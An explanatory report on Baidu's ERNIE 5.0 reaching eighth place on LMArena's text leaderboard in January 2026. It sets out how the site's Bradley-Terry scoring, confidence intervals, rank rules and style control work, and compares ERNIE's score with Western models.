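# ERNIE 5.0 on the LMArena text leaderboard in January 2026, compared with Western frontier models

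## What are ERNIE 5.0 and LMArena, and what was reported in January 2026?

On January 15, 2026, ERNIE-5.0-0110, a version of the Chinese internet company Baidu's AI model ERNIE 5.0, ranked eighth on LMArena's text leaderboard with 1,460 points. LMArena is a public website that ranks AI models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. No other Chinese model ranked higher. In LMArena's ranking for math prompts, ERNIE-5.0-0110 came second to GPT-5.2-High, an OpenAI model in a setting that lets it reason at length before it answers. The Decoder, in *Ernie 5.0*, reported that Baidu's model was level with OpenAI's slightly older GPT-5.1-High and that the next best Chinese entry was GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

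### Baidu and its ERNIE models

Baidu, founded in 2000, runs China's biggest search engine. It also sells cloud computing, operates a driverless taxi service called Apollo Go and owns a chip unit, Kunlunxin. ERNIE is the name of both its family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them (in Chinese, Wenxin and Wenxin Yiyan respectively). Baidu (2026) reported that its ERNIE Assistant had 202 million monthly users in December 2025. The company needs the models to do well because its older advertising business is shrinking. Its total revenue fell 3 percent in 2025 as a result, while revenue from what it calls its AI-powered business grew 48 percent.

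Baidu has compared ERNIE with American models for years. In October 2023, after a weak first rollout unsettled investors, it claimed that its chatbot was as good as ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2023). In March 2025 it cited several industry benchmarks and said that ERNIE 4.5 beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at generating text, according to Fortune (2025). Those were Baidu's claims about its own product, whereas the LMArena result came from the votes of people who did not know whose model they were judging.

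### How Baidu built ERNIE 5.0

Baidu first showed ERNIE 5.0 on November 13, 2025, at its annual Baidu World event, and opened a preview to the public. Baidu (2025) called the model "natively omni-modal". It can take in and produce text, images, audio and video. Baidu trained it on all four together from the start, while many systems with that range begin as language models and have separate components for pictures or sound added later.

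The ERNIE Team at Baidu explains the method in its *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026). The system first converts all data into tokens, the small units that such models process (in text, a token is a word or part of one). The model then trains on a single task, predicting what comes next. In text, this is the next token. In images, it is the next finer level of detail, in video both the next frame and the next level of detail, and in audio the next piece of encoded sound.

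The team defends this design by arguing that components added late produce an "ability seesaw", where a gain in one medium reduces performance in another. The LMArena rank is only slightly relevant to that argument. ERNIE 5.0 shares its capacity among four media and still placed near the top on text alone, so the sharing cannot have greatly harmed its text answers. Testing whether it helped them would require a comparison with an equivalent text-only model of the same size.

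ERNIE 5.0 is also very large, with 2.4 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to Baidu. A conventional network uses every parameter to process every token. ERNIE 5.0 is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits much of the network into many small sub-networks called experts. A component called the router picks a few experts for each token, so under 3 percent of the parameters are active at a time. *Baidu's Multimodal Bids*, from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the maximum at 72 billion. Processing a token therefore takes as much computation as in a conventional model less than a thirtieth the size, but Baidu's servers still have to store all 2.4 trillion parameters.

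Baidu's earlier models sent text and images to separate groups of experts. In ERNIE 5.0, the router selects from one shared pool without using a label for each token's medium. Although nobody assigns subjects to the experts, the ERNIE Team found that they specialized during training, mostly by the kind of task rather than by medium.

Zheng (2026) reported in the China Daily article *Baidu releases latest version of its Ernie chatbot* that Baidu also brought in 835 human experts, from fields including finance, healthcare, mathematics and literature, to supply knowledge and judge the model's output. Their work covered both creative quality and logical rigor. Some of that effort presumably goes into producing answers that people like to read, which also earn votes on LMArena.

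While Baidu trained the full ERNIE 5.0 model, it also trained smaller models inside it, repeatedly sampling sub-models with fewer layers or fewer experts and improving them in the same run. The ERNIE Team reports almost full performance with 35.8 percent of the total parameters and 53.7 percent of the active ones. Baidu released a successor, ERNIE 5.1, in May 2026. Codersera's *Baidu ERNIE 5.1* puts it at roughly a third of ERNIE 5.0's total parameters and half of its active ones. Because these proportions are so similar, ERNIE 5.1 appears to have grown out of one of the sub-models.

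Outsiders cannot check the model's size or design because Baidu did not release its weights, the learned parameters needed to run it. This was a change of policy. Early in 2025, under pressure from the popular models of its Chinese rival DeepSeek, Baidu had promised to make its ERNIE models open-source from June 30 of that year. As late as November 2025, it published the weights of a small ERNIE 4.5 model with 28 billion parameters, free even for commercial use. With ERNIE 5.0, it followed its American competitors in keeping the weights private. *Baidu's 2.4 trillion param GPT rival goes GA, investors love it*, published by The Stack, pointed out that Baidu still puts the parameter count in its headlines, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not disclose the counts for their recent closed models.

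### LMArena from the user's side

On LMArena, a visitor types a prompt and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor votes for the better answer and only then learns which models wrote them. Arena's *How It Works* describes this process, called a battle, in much the same steps. After each vote, the site draws two new models for the next prompt. A statistical model uses the votes to give each AI model an Arena score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other.

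Visitors can also pick models by name, either to compare two or to chat with one, but none of this counted toward the rankings in January 2026. According to LMArena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous affect the leaderboard, so that a famous name cannot sway voters. The *FAQ* also explains that the codenames visitors sometimes see after a vote belong to models that companies are testing before release.

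LMArena has no answer key, so a vote records which answer the person who asked the question preferred. On a hard math prompt, that answer may be wrong. But LMArena said in June 2025 that around 70 percent of the prompts each month were new, which makes it harder for a company to train a model on the questions in advance than with a fixed test.

### The company behind the site

LMArena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Two researchers there founded it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). It first belonged to a research collective called LMSYS, which gave it its own website in September 2024, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). In 2025 the project became a company and raised $100 million. On January 6, 2026, nine days before the ERNIE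 result, it announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. In its funding post, LMArena reported 50 million votes since the previous May across its text, image, video and other rankings.

LMArena has sold evaluations to businesses and AI laboratories since September 2025, so some of its customers are the kind of company whose models it ranks. When the research project became a business, its team promised that "our leaderboard will never be biased towards (or against) any provider", as quoted in Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. LMArena also has a commercial reason to keep this promise, since AI laboratories are unlikely to pay for measurements that nobody trusts.

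LMArena renamed itself Arena on January 28, 2026. Reports on ERNIE 5.0 from that January therefore use the old name, and the same leaderboard appears in later reports as Arena or Text Arena. When it announced the change, the company reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries.

### The order of events in January

LMArena added ERNIE-5.0-0110 to its text leaderboard on January 14, 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The last four digits seem to be a date, January 10; the names of Baidu's preview versions, which had been on the site since November, follow the same pattern. The press quoted the ranking from January 15. Baidu made ERNIE 5.0 generally available a week later, on January 22, to individual users through the ERNIE app and website and to businesses through its cloud platform, Qianfan.

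The technical report came out on February 4. For almost three weeks before that, people could judge the new version only by LMArena votes, Baidu's statements and their own testing. The Decoder noted at the release that there was no detailed documentation.

In its results statement, Baidu describes the January release as "an updated version of ERNIE 5.0", without giving a version number. The Decoder treated the released model as the one on the leaderboard, which is the natural reading given the dates. Assessments of the November preview, however, apply to an earlier model.

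### What the text leaderboard did not test

Much of what Baidu advertised about ERNIE 5.0 had no influence on its text leaderboard rank, because that leaderboard is based on battles in which models answer text prompts with text. The ability to draw or understand speech doesn't improve a model's rank. LMArena also filters out requests for pictures that users send there by mistake.

LMArena has other leaderboards for some of these abilities, including the Vision Arena, which covers questions about images. The changelog lists two ERNIE 5.0 previews on the Vision Arena, from November 21 and January 7, neither of which ever joined the text leaderboard. ERNIE-5.0-0110 joined only the text leaderboard. VentureBeat described the first preview on the text leaderboard as a variant "tailored for textual performance". The 1,460 points therefore apply to one build of the model and don't measure the builds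 that answered questions about images.

LMArena also ranks models on generating images and video, but ERNIE 5.0 did not appear in those rankings that winter. LMArena has no audio leaderboard. The evidence for ERNIE 5.0's abilities in these media came mainly from Baidu, which tested the preview itself and reported top scores on three benchmarks for reading documents and charts. Baidu called the audio results competitive but, as DeepLearning.AI observed, published no specific figures.

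### How the press and the stock market took it

Baidu's shares jumped around the release. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also carries market news, they reached HK$160.90 in Hong Kong on January 22, up nearly 10 percent, after gaining 8.2 percent on the Nasdaq the session before. The Stack reported that the company's value rose by $1.67 billion, which doesn't match MEXC's figures. Baidu has about 2.7 billion ordinary shares, so at HK$160.90 the company was worth about $56 billion, and a rise of nearly 10 percent would have added about $5 billion. Perhaps The Stack used the price from a different hour.

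It is hard to say how much of the jump ERNIE 5.0 caused. Nyaga (2026) reported in *How high can the Baidu stock price get* that the shares had already reached HK$143.40 by January 2, over 93 percent above their 2025 low, on news that Baidu's chip unit had filed to go public. On January 20 Baidu published new user figures for its AI assistant, according to the financial site Parameter. The Nasdaq gain came before the launch event, and the leaderboard result was a week old by then. Still, investors had reacted to ERNIE news before. Fortune (2025) reported that when Baidu made its chatbot free in February 2025, the shares rose by as much as 12 percent during the day and closed up 5.5 percent.

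Press coverage was mostly favorable, and outlets that cited the rank used it as brief evidence of the model's quality. The Decoder called the model China's best on LMArena in its headline, and The Stack mentioned in its second paragraph that the model now ranked ahead of "ChatGPT 5.1". Zheng's report for China Daily did not mention the leaderboard and quoted unnamed industry figures who saw the release as a sign of China's capacity for independent innovation.

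The least favorable assessment came two months earlier, in November, when DeepLearning.AI wrote that the long-awaited model "appears to fall short of expectations". It noted that the preview trailed two Chinese rivals, Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2-Thinking, on LMArena, and that Baidu was comparing it with Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 after both companies had released newer models. The first criticism no longer applied in January, when ERNIE 5.0 ranked above every other Chinese model. The second still applied, because reports of the launch repeated Baidu's claim that ERNIE 5.0 outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. By then, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had been on the text leaderboard for two months and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-High for five weeks.

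## How does LMArena turn votes into a score and a rank?

LMArena calculates ERNIE-5.0-0110's score of 1,460 points and its eighth place from the same votes, but in separate steps. It samples pairs of models, discards unsuitable votes, fits a statistical model to the rest, estimates how far chance could have moved each score, and then assigns ranks. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described most of this method while the site was still a research project. LMArena has since changed several parts, including the rule for assigning ranks, which it replaced two months before the January result.

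### Which votes count

The site chooses the two models in a battle. Chiang and colleagues drew a pair more often when another vote on it would reduce the uncertainty most, because a battle between a very strong and a very weak model mostly confirms what is already known. In their simulation, this cut the votes needed to estimate the win rates between pairs from 6,800 with random drawing to 4,400. The votes needed to estimate the scores fell only slightly, from 17,200 to 16,400.

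LMArena's later policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026), is closer to equal treatment. Public models typically have the same chance of appearing, but new and leading models get extra battles. The site lists a model once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

After reading both answers, the visitor chooses one of four options, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as "A is better", "B is better", "tie", and "both are bad". A "both are bad" vote favors neither model, so it cannot lower both scores. An Arena score measures how a model compares with the others on the site, so if every model improved equally, the scores would stay the same.

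Chiang and colleagues also checked how reliable the votes were. They gave a sample of battles to graduate students, who fact-checked the answers for three to five minutes each without knowing which model wrote them. The students agreed with the original voter in 73 to 83 percent of cases and with each other in 79 to 90 percent. The paper attributes most of the difference to voters overlooking factual errors. The answers came from 2023 models, and a 2026 model's mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

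LMArena then discards some votes. According to Arena's changelog, as of July 2025 the site limits how many votes it keeps on the most frequent 0.5 percent of prompts, which removes around 10 percent of all votes. It also drops votes from conversations that a language model flags because the user tries to find out which model is answering, for example by asking its name. These make up less than 4 percent of votes.

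In September 2025 LMArena added a filter for users whose votes look arbitrary. The changelog gives no details, but Chiang and colleagues had earlier tested a filter that compares each vote with previous votes on the same two models and flags users who depart from the usual pattern too often. They tried it on 25 normal users and 25 anomalous ones, who had, for instance, typed "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the anomalous users and one normal user. If the current filter works similarly, it rarely discards honest voters but misses many careless ones.

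### The Bradley–Terry fit

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that describes each competitor by a single number. On LMArena's scale it reads:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((sB − sA)/400))

Here P(A beats B) is the probability that a voter prefers model A's answer to model B's, sA is A's Arena score and sB is B's. The 400, a convention from chess ratings, sets the scale of the scores. If the scores are equal, the exponent is zero and the formula gives 50 percent. If A leads by 400 points, A should win ten battles for every one it loses.

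LMArena looks for the scores that make the observed votes most likely. In an invented example with three models, Ash beats Birch in 60 of 100 battles, Birch beats Cedar in 60 of 100, and Ash and Cedar never meet. A record of 60 to 40 means odds of 1.5, which correspond to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. The fit therefore puts Ash about 70 points above Birch, and Birch about 70 above Cedar. Multiplying the two odds gives 2.25, so Ash should beat Cedar about 69 percent of the time. The leaderboard can rank two models that have hardly ever faced each other in the same way, through their results against other models.

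Now suppose Ash and Cedar do meet, and Ash wins 75 of 100 battles. No three scores reproduce 60, 60 and 75 percent exactly. The fit puts neighbors 86 points apart, which predicts that Ash beats Birch 62.1 percent of the time, Birch beats Cedar equally often, and Ash beats Cedar 72.9 percent of the time. Each model's predicted wins add up to its actual total. For Ash, the predicted wins are 62.1 plus 72.9, which equals the 135 battles it won.

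Chiang and colleagues write the formula with powers of e instead of powers of 10. Multiplying their coefficients by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, and adding a constant gives Arena scores. The constant is arbitrary because votes only measure differences between models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1,124 points in the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package LMArena uses to compute its rankings, but it had 1,451 on LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* in October 2025. A score like 1,460 is therefore meaningful only when compared with other scores from the same leaderboard, preferably on the same day.

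The formula only allows for a win or a loss, so a tie usually counts as half a win for each side. Chiang and colleagues allow for results between 0 and 1. Half-wins pull every win rate toward 50 percent, which brings the scores closer together. For example, in a 2026 ranking that Arena published with and without ties, the leading model had 1,526 points from 4,273 votes when ties were included and 1,550 points from 3,309 votes when they weren't.

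#### Why LMArena dropped Elo

Until December 2023 the site used Elo, the chess rating system. Elo adjusts two ratings after every game, so recent games weigh more and the order of the games affects the result. That suits players whose skill changes, but the skill of an AI model is more or less constant, as Clayton points out in a blog post on the leaderboard. The Bradley–Terry fit that replaced Elo uses all the votes at once, regardless of order, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that the switch made the ratings significantly more stable.

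#### Correcting for uneven sampling

If LMArena draws some pairs far more often than others, those pairs could have too much influence on the scores. Suppose Ash and Cedar had fought 1,000 battles instead of 100, with Ash again winning 75 percent. An unweighted fit would then put Ash 94 points above Birch instead of 86, although no vote between Ash and Birch had changed. LMArena prevents this by weighting each battle in inverse proportion to how often those two models meet, which keeps the lead at 86 points. According to the changelog, the weights also make the scores more variable, so the confidence intervals are wider and more models count as tied.

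Even with weighting, a single number represents a model's strength against every opponent, which is a simplification. If Ash beat Birch, Birch beat Cedar and Cedar beat Ash, all by the same margin, the fit would give them identical scores and predict a 50 percent chance of winning in each pairing. University of Michigan (2025) researchers found that different ranking methods, and different implementations of them, can produce different results from the same crowdsourced votes.

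### What a gap in points means

A 10-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 51.4 percent, counting ties as half-wins. Over 100 battles, the higher-scoring model would finish less than three wins ahead on average. The expected win rate rises to 54.2 percent with a 29-point lead and 64 percent with a 100-point lead.

Gaps near the top of the text leaderboard are usually at the low end of this range. In LMArena's October 2025 overview, the top ten models were within 17 points of each other. By the formula, the first model has a 52.4 percent chance of beating the tenth. Someone who used both for an afternoon would probably not notice which one ranked higher.

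### How uncertain a score is

A model's score becomes less uncertain as it receives more votes. If a model has n battles against an equal opponent, its win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√n, the same as the share of heads in n coin tosses. Near 50 percent, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 Arena points, so the score has a standard error of about 347/√n points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 681/√n points, so halving it takes four times as many votes. The interval is about ±15 points at 2,000 votes and ±7 at 10,000.

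The estimate agrees well with LMArena's published intervals. The first row below is the November 2025 preview of ERNIE 5.0, with figures from Aigazine. The other rows are models from Arena's 2026 ranking with ties included.

| Votes | Estimate from 681/√n | Published interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2,132 | ±14.7 | ±13 |
| 4,273 | ±10.4 | ±10 |
| 12,696 | ±6.0 | ±6 |
| 20,779 | ±4.7 | ±5 |
| 84,375 | ±2.3 | ±3 |

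Ties, the weights and the uncertainty in the opponents' scores could explain the small differences. Ties make results vary less than coin tosses do, which narrows the real intervals, while the other two factors widen them.

LMArena's calculation handles all the models together. Until July 2025, the site estimated the intervals by bootstrapping, which meant drawing many random samples from its own votes, refitting the scores to each sample and measuring how much they varied. It now uses a direct formula, which gave nearly the same intervals with much less computation. The formula is a "sandwich" estimate, a type that Chiang and colleagues favored in 2024. It combines how sharply the fit worsens when a score moves away from its best value with how widely individual votes scatter around the predictions. With large numbers of votes, it remains valid even if the Bradley–Terry formula is only approximately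 true.

In the package's sample output, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score has a variance of 10.85. The square root is 3.29, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives an interval of ±6.5.

Two models' intervals can overlap even when the difference between their scores is too large to be chance. If each score is uncertain by ±6 and the errors are independent, the difference is uncertain by about ±8.5, but the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 12. By the rough rule above, two models 10 points apart need about 9,300 votes each before the difference exceeds its margin of error, and about 18,500 each before their intervals stop overlapping.

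These intervals account only for random error. Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mostly AI hobbyists and researchers. If their tastes are unusual, more votes from them will make the score more precise but not more representative.

### Two rules for assigning ranks

LMArena changed its rank rule between ERNIE 5.0's first appearance on the text leaderboard and the January result. Under the old rule, which Chiang and colleagues defined, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose entire confidence interval lay above its own. Models with overlapping intervals could therefore share a rank. On the October 2025 overview, the top ten models ranked 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3, and OpenAI's GPT-5-High ranked second with the eighth-highest score.

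The first ERNIE preview joined on November 7, 2025, while this rule was in force. Baidu's developer account announced a tied second place with 1,432 points, according to Aigazine. With an interval of ±13, the preview's score could have been as high as 1,445. In the October scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was at 1,451 with more than 54,000 votes, so it would have had an interval of roughly ±3, entirely above 1,445. The next model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning, was at 1,446 with some 21,000 votes, and its interval would have extended down to about 1,441. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore clearly better than the preview, which put the preview in second place.

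Ranked by score alone, the preview would have come about eleventh, because ten models in the October overview had at least 1,434 points. Its small number of votes helped its rank by widening its interval. A wider interval overlaps with those of more of the models above, and the old rule resolved every overlap in the lower model's favor. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that their method made it unlikely that any model would rank worse than it deserved, but didn't similarly prevent models from ranking better than they deserved.

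LMArena published its new ranking method on November 14, 2025, a week after the preview joined. Each model now has a "raw rank", which follows the order of the scores with no shared places, and a "rank spread", which runs from the best to the worst position the intervals allow. LMArena still uses its old rule to calculate the best position. For the worst position, it counts every other model whose interval reaches above the bottom of the model's own interval, then adds one.

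LMArena's *Search Arena* (2025), which ranks models with web search and was last updated on December 3, already has the new format. Two models with 1,138 points each are in sixth and seventh place, and both have a rank spread of 4 to 10.

ERNIE-5.0-0110's eighth place in January 2026 is therefore a raw rank, meaning that seven models had higher scores. The tied second place in November came from the older, more generous rule, so the two ranks are not directly comparable. ERNIE 5.0's score rose by 28 points over those two months, even though its listed rank fell six places.

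LMArena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a looser test than overlapping score intervals. In the December search ranking, the fifth model had 1,139 points and the eleventh had 1,125, each with an interval of ±5, so their intervals didn't overlap. But the fifth model's rank spread was 4 to 8 and the eleventh's was 8 to 11, so by LMArena's definition they were tied.

### Style control

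People tend to prefer long answers with tidy formatting, so a model can win votes through length and formatting without being more correct. LMArena adjusts for this with style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced. The Bradley–Terry fit normally predicts each vote from the difference between two models' scores. Style control adds four terms to that difference, for answer length, headers, bold text and lists, and estimates the effect of each from the votes.

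Each term uses a relative difference, (A − B)/(A + B), which LMSYS then puts on a common scale. For length, A and B are the two answers' token counts. A 20-token gap is a relative difference of 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

Length had by far the largest effect. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. One unit of extra length on the common scale was worth about 43 Arena points, enough to raise a model's win rate against an equally good one from 50 to 56 percent. The other three features were worth 3 to 5 points each. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, presumably because longer answers also contain more lists.

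The correction moved some models many places. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini dropped from sixth to eleventh and xAI's Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. (These ranks follow the old rule.) GPT-4o-mini's high rank had puzzled many users, and the result suggests they were right to be suspicious.

Style control can also correct too much. LMSYS acknowledged that some answers are long for a good reason, for example because they reach the correct result by working through a problem step by step. The fit may then attribute to length votes that these answers won through their reasoning. To separate the two effects, LMSYS would have had to vary the length of answers experimentally while keeping their substance the same, which it had not yet done.

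The four terms also leave out tone, so a cheerful model can keep an advantage under basic style control. Arena later tested an extended version that added emoji and the warmth of the answer, as judged by a language model. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, the same win rate a 100-point lead would give, though some of that may be because better models are also friendlier. When the extra terms were included, expressive models such as xAI's Grok-3 fell and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

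ERNIE-5.0-0110's score of 1,460 very probably includes the basic style correction. On August 26, 2025, LMArena announced that its search leaderboard, launched about three weeks earlier, would default to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. This exception makes sense only if style control was the default elsewhere. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* also lists style control as the text leaderboard's default view, though for October 2026.

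### The changes of January and May 2026

On January 13, 2026, one day before it listed ERNIE-5.0-0110, LMArena switched to a new data pipeline. It applied the existing filters more consistently across all votes, including the filter for users who try to identify a model. It also extended the removal of repeated votes to the text-to-image and video rankings. According to the changelog, the ranks changed minimally, but the scores of models with few votes may shift more.

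The timing of the pipeline change hardly affects the comparison with Western models. All the models on the January 15 leaderboard had gone through the new pipeline, so ERNIE-5.0-0110 gained no advantage from arriving a day later. The change matters more for comparisons over time. The November preview's score of 1,432 was based on the old pipeline and few votes, and LMArena expected the largest swings in such cases. Part of the 28-point rise could therefore come from the filtering.

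LMArena publishes the code that computes its rankings, so anyone can check the method by running it on the votes the company has released. Those votes are only a fraction of the total, so nobody outside LMArena can check the exact January figures, including the score of 1,460 points.

A larger change followed on May 12, 2026, when the site began counting votes from a new kind of battle. Since March, it had been turning 10 percent of visitors' single-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. These battles start mid-conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder and to involve more coding.

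LMArena found two biases in the new votes. Visitors favored the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model they had just been talking to. The second bias could come from familiarity, since an answer in the style of the previous ones fits the conversation better. LMArena corrected for both as it did for style, by adding a term for each to the Bradley–Terry fit.

Neither bias affected the January result, because single-model chats did not count toward the rankings then. The company also planned to add the votes it had collected from these chats since March. Arena scores from mid-May therefore reflect a different mix of prompts, so a model's score could shift slightly even if the model had not changed.

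## How did ERNIE 5.0 rank against Western models, and how long did the rank last?

In January 2026, ERNIE-5.0-0110 trailed the newest models from Google, xAI and Anthropic on the text leaderboard and was about level with OpenAI's strongest entry. It held eighth place for at most about three weeks. On November 22, 2026, it ranked 94th of 427 models.

### The top of the leaderboard in mid-January

AI Info Trend's *2026 AI Model Leaderboards* (2026) lists the top five models on the text leaderboard in early 2026. The article credits Google's Gemini 3 series with the top three places, even though its own list has an xAI model in second. But its scores agree well with LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the leaderboard from December 5. Four of the five models were already on that leaderboard, and their scores had since changed by only 2 to 4 points, less than their confidence intervals of ±7 or ±8.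 The fifth, Gemini 3 Flash, was added on December 17.

The December leaderboard gives developers and not model names, but the listing dates in Arena's changelog leave little doubt about which model is which.

| Place | Model | Developer | Joined the text leaderboard | Score in early 2026 | Score and votes on December 5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 18, 2025 | 1,489 | 1,491 ±7 (13,801 votes) |
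| 2 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | xAI | November 17, 2025 | 1,477 | 1,481 ±7 (14,412 votes) |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Flash | Google | December 17, 2025 | 1,471 | not yet on it |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking | Anthropic | November 26, 2025 | 1,468 | 1,471 ±8 (7,980 votes) |
| 5 | Grok 4.1 | xAI | November 17, 2025 | 1,467 | 1,463 ±7 (14,324 votes) |
| 8 | ERNIE-5.0-0110 | Baidu | January 14, 2026 | 1,460 | not yet on it |

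The models in sixth and seventh place must have had between 1,460 and 1,467 points. One was very probably Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning, which had 1,462 points in December. The other could have been GPT-5.1-High, which had 1,457 in December, or a version of Gemini 3 Flash that does very little reasoning. Arena later released the full history of its leaderboards as a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, so anyone can look up the two models.

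All of these Western models joined the leaderboard between November 17 and December 17, 2025, which makes ERNIE-5.0-0110 the newest of the eight. Baidu had at least four more weeks than its competitors and still finished below them. However, ERNIE was the only Chinese model in the top ten, according to AI CERTs' *ERNIE-5.0 cracks global top-10 leaderboard*.

AI CERTs dates the ranking to January 12, two days before LMArena listed the model. This may be a mistake, or LMArena may have stopped counting votes on January 12 and published the result on January 14.

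### How firm eighth place was

ERNIE's score came from few votes. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2026), a January 16 ranking for longer prompts, lists three Baidu entries, with 1,079, 1,135 and 2,424 votes. The last two are evidently preview versions, which leaves ERNIE-5.0-0110 as the entry with 1,079. Two previews later had 4,736 and 9,727 votes on the full text leaderboard, so longer prompts would account for 24 and 25 percent of their votes. If the share was similar for ERNIE-5.0-0110, it had about 4,400 votes in total.

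ERNIE's score came from 4,400 votes, so it is uncertain by about ±10 points under the 681/√n rule, and its true level was probably between 1,450 and 1,470. Only Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Thinking were clearly above that range. The 17-point gap between ERNIE and Grok 4.1 Thinking was larger than the roughly 12 points that chance could explain. The gaps to Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking (8 points) and Grok 4.1 (7 points) were within that margin.

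ERNIE's true rank could also have been lower than eighth. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,451 ±4 points in December, and two older Anthropic models had 1,448 with intervals of ±4 and ±5, so all three could have been as good as ERNIE. Eighth was the best single estimate, but under LMArena's rules for rank spreads, ERNIE's place could have been anywhere from about third to eleventh or lower.

### ERNIE 5.0 against each Western company

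ERNIE 5.0 trailed the best models from Google, xAI and Anthropic by small margins. Gemini 3 Pro led it by 29 points, so ERNIE could expect to win 45.8 percent of their battles, counting ties as half-wins. Grok 4.1 Thinking led by 17 points and Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking by 8, which put ERNIE's expected win rates against them at 47.6 and 48.8 percent.

The models that ERNIE matched or beat were mostly older. The Decoder put ERNIE ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from the generation before the current leaders. LMArena had listed Gemini 2.5 Pro well before October and added Claude Sonnet 4.5 on October 2. The Decoder also called ERNIE "on par" with GPT-5.1-High, which was from the same generation as the models ranked above ERNIE. LMArena added it on November 19, a day after Gemini 3 Pro.

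Later votes provide a check on all three comparisons. Arena's ranking from late October or November 2026 lists developers, prices and vote counts, but it doesn't name the models either. Its entries are in nearly the same order as on the November 22 leaderboard, which does name them, and the prices fit. In the ranking, ERNIE-5.0-0110 has 36,162 votes and a score of 1,446 ±4.

| Western model | ERNIE's lead in January | ERNIE's expected win rate | ERNIE's lead in autumn | ERNIE's expected win rate |
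|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-High | 3 points | 50.4% | −9 points | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 points | 51.3% | 1 point | 50.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 12 points | 51.7% | −9 or −10 points | 48.6–48.7% |

The January leads are approximate because they compare ERNIE's score of 1,460 with the other models' scores from December 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had two entries, one with extended reasoning and one without, and there is some doubt about which is the right one to use. Both had 1,448 points, though they were a point apart in autumn.

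"On par" was the right description of ERNIE 5.0 and GPT-5.1-High in January, because ERNIE's 3-point lead was well within the margin of error of 12 points. Later votes also count against The Stack's claim that ERNIE was ahead, since GPT-5.1-High now leads by 9 points with a margin of error of about 6. Either OpenAI's model was slightly better all along, or it became so as the prompts and opponents changed.

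ERNIE's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro was also within the margin of error and has since almost vanished. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 12 points, just outside the margin of about 11, but ERNIE later fell behind. With so few votes for ERNIE, a score 10 points too high would not have been unusual, and it would have inflated all three leads.

The four models were about equally popular, with win rates between 48.6 and 51.7 percent. Their order affects which one headlines name first, but users would be unlikely to notice the differences in practice.

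### Where GPT-5.2-High stood

GPT-5.2-High, the only model to beat ERNIE in math, did worse than ERNIE overall. It was not among the top five models listed by AI Info Trend, so it was sixth at best in January, and later votes suggest it ranked well below ERNIE. In Arena's autumn ranking, it has 1,437 ±4 points, 9 fewer than ERNIE and 18 fewer than its predecessor, GPT-5.1-High.

It is odd that GPT-5.2-High scored below GPT-5.1-High, since it was newer and more capable. But its strengths were in technical work, and the overall ranking covers whatever visitors ask. AI Info Trend lists it second on LMArena's separate web development leaderboard, with 1,480 points, behind Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking. On everyday prompts, visitors apparently liked its answers less than those of GPT-5.1-High. ERNIE 5.0 was therefore probably ahead of OpenAI's latest model in the overall ranking in January, although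 launch coverage tended to compare it with GPT-5.1.

Some press coverage of the math result also wrongly described GPT-5.2-High as unreleased, which would have made ERNIE the best model in math that people could use. LMArena had added GPT-5.2-High to its web development leaderboard on December 11, 2025, and to its text leaderboard on December 16, four weeks before it added ERNIE-5.0-0110.

### How long eighth place lasted

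The next strong competitor, Kimi K2.5 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined the text leaderboard on January 27, 13 days after ERNIE. Five more models followed by February 19. All six score higher than ERNIE in Arena's autumn ranking.

| Model | Developer | Joined the text leaderboard | Score in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.0-0110 | Baidu | January 14 | 1,446 ±4 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | Moonshot AI | January 27 | 1,450 ±3 |
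| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 6 | 1,496 ±3 |
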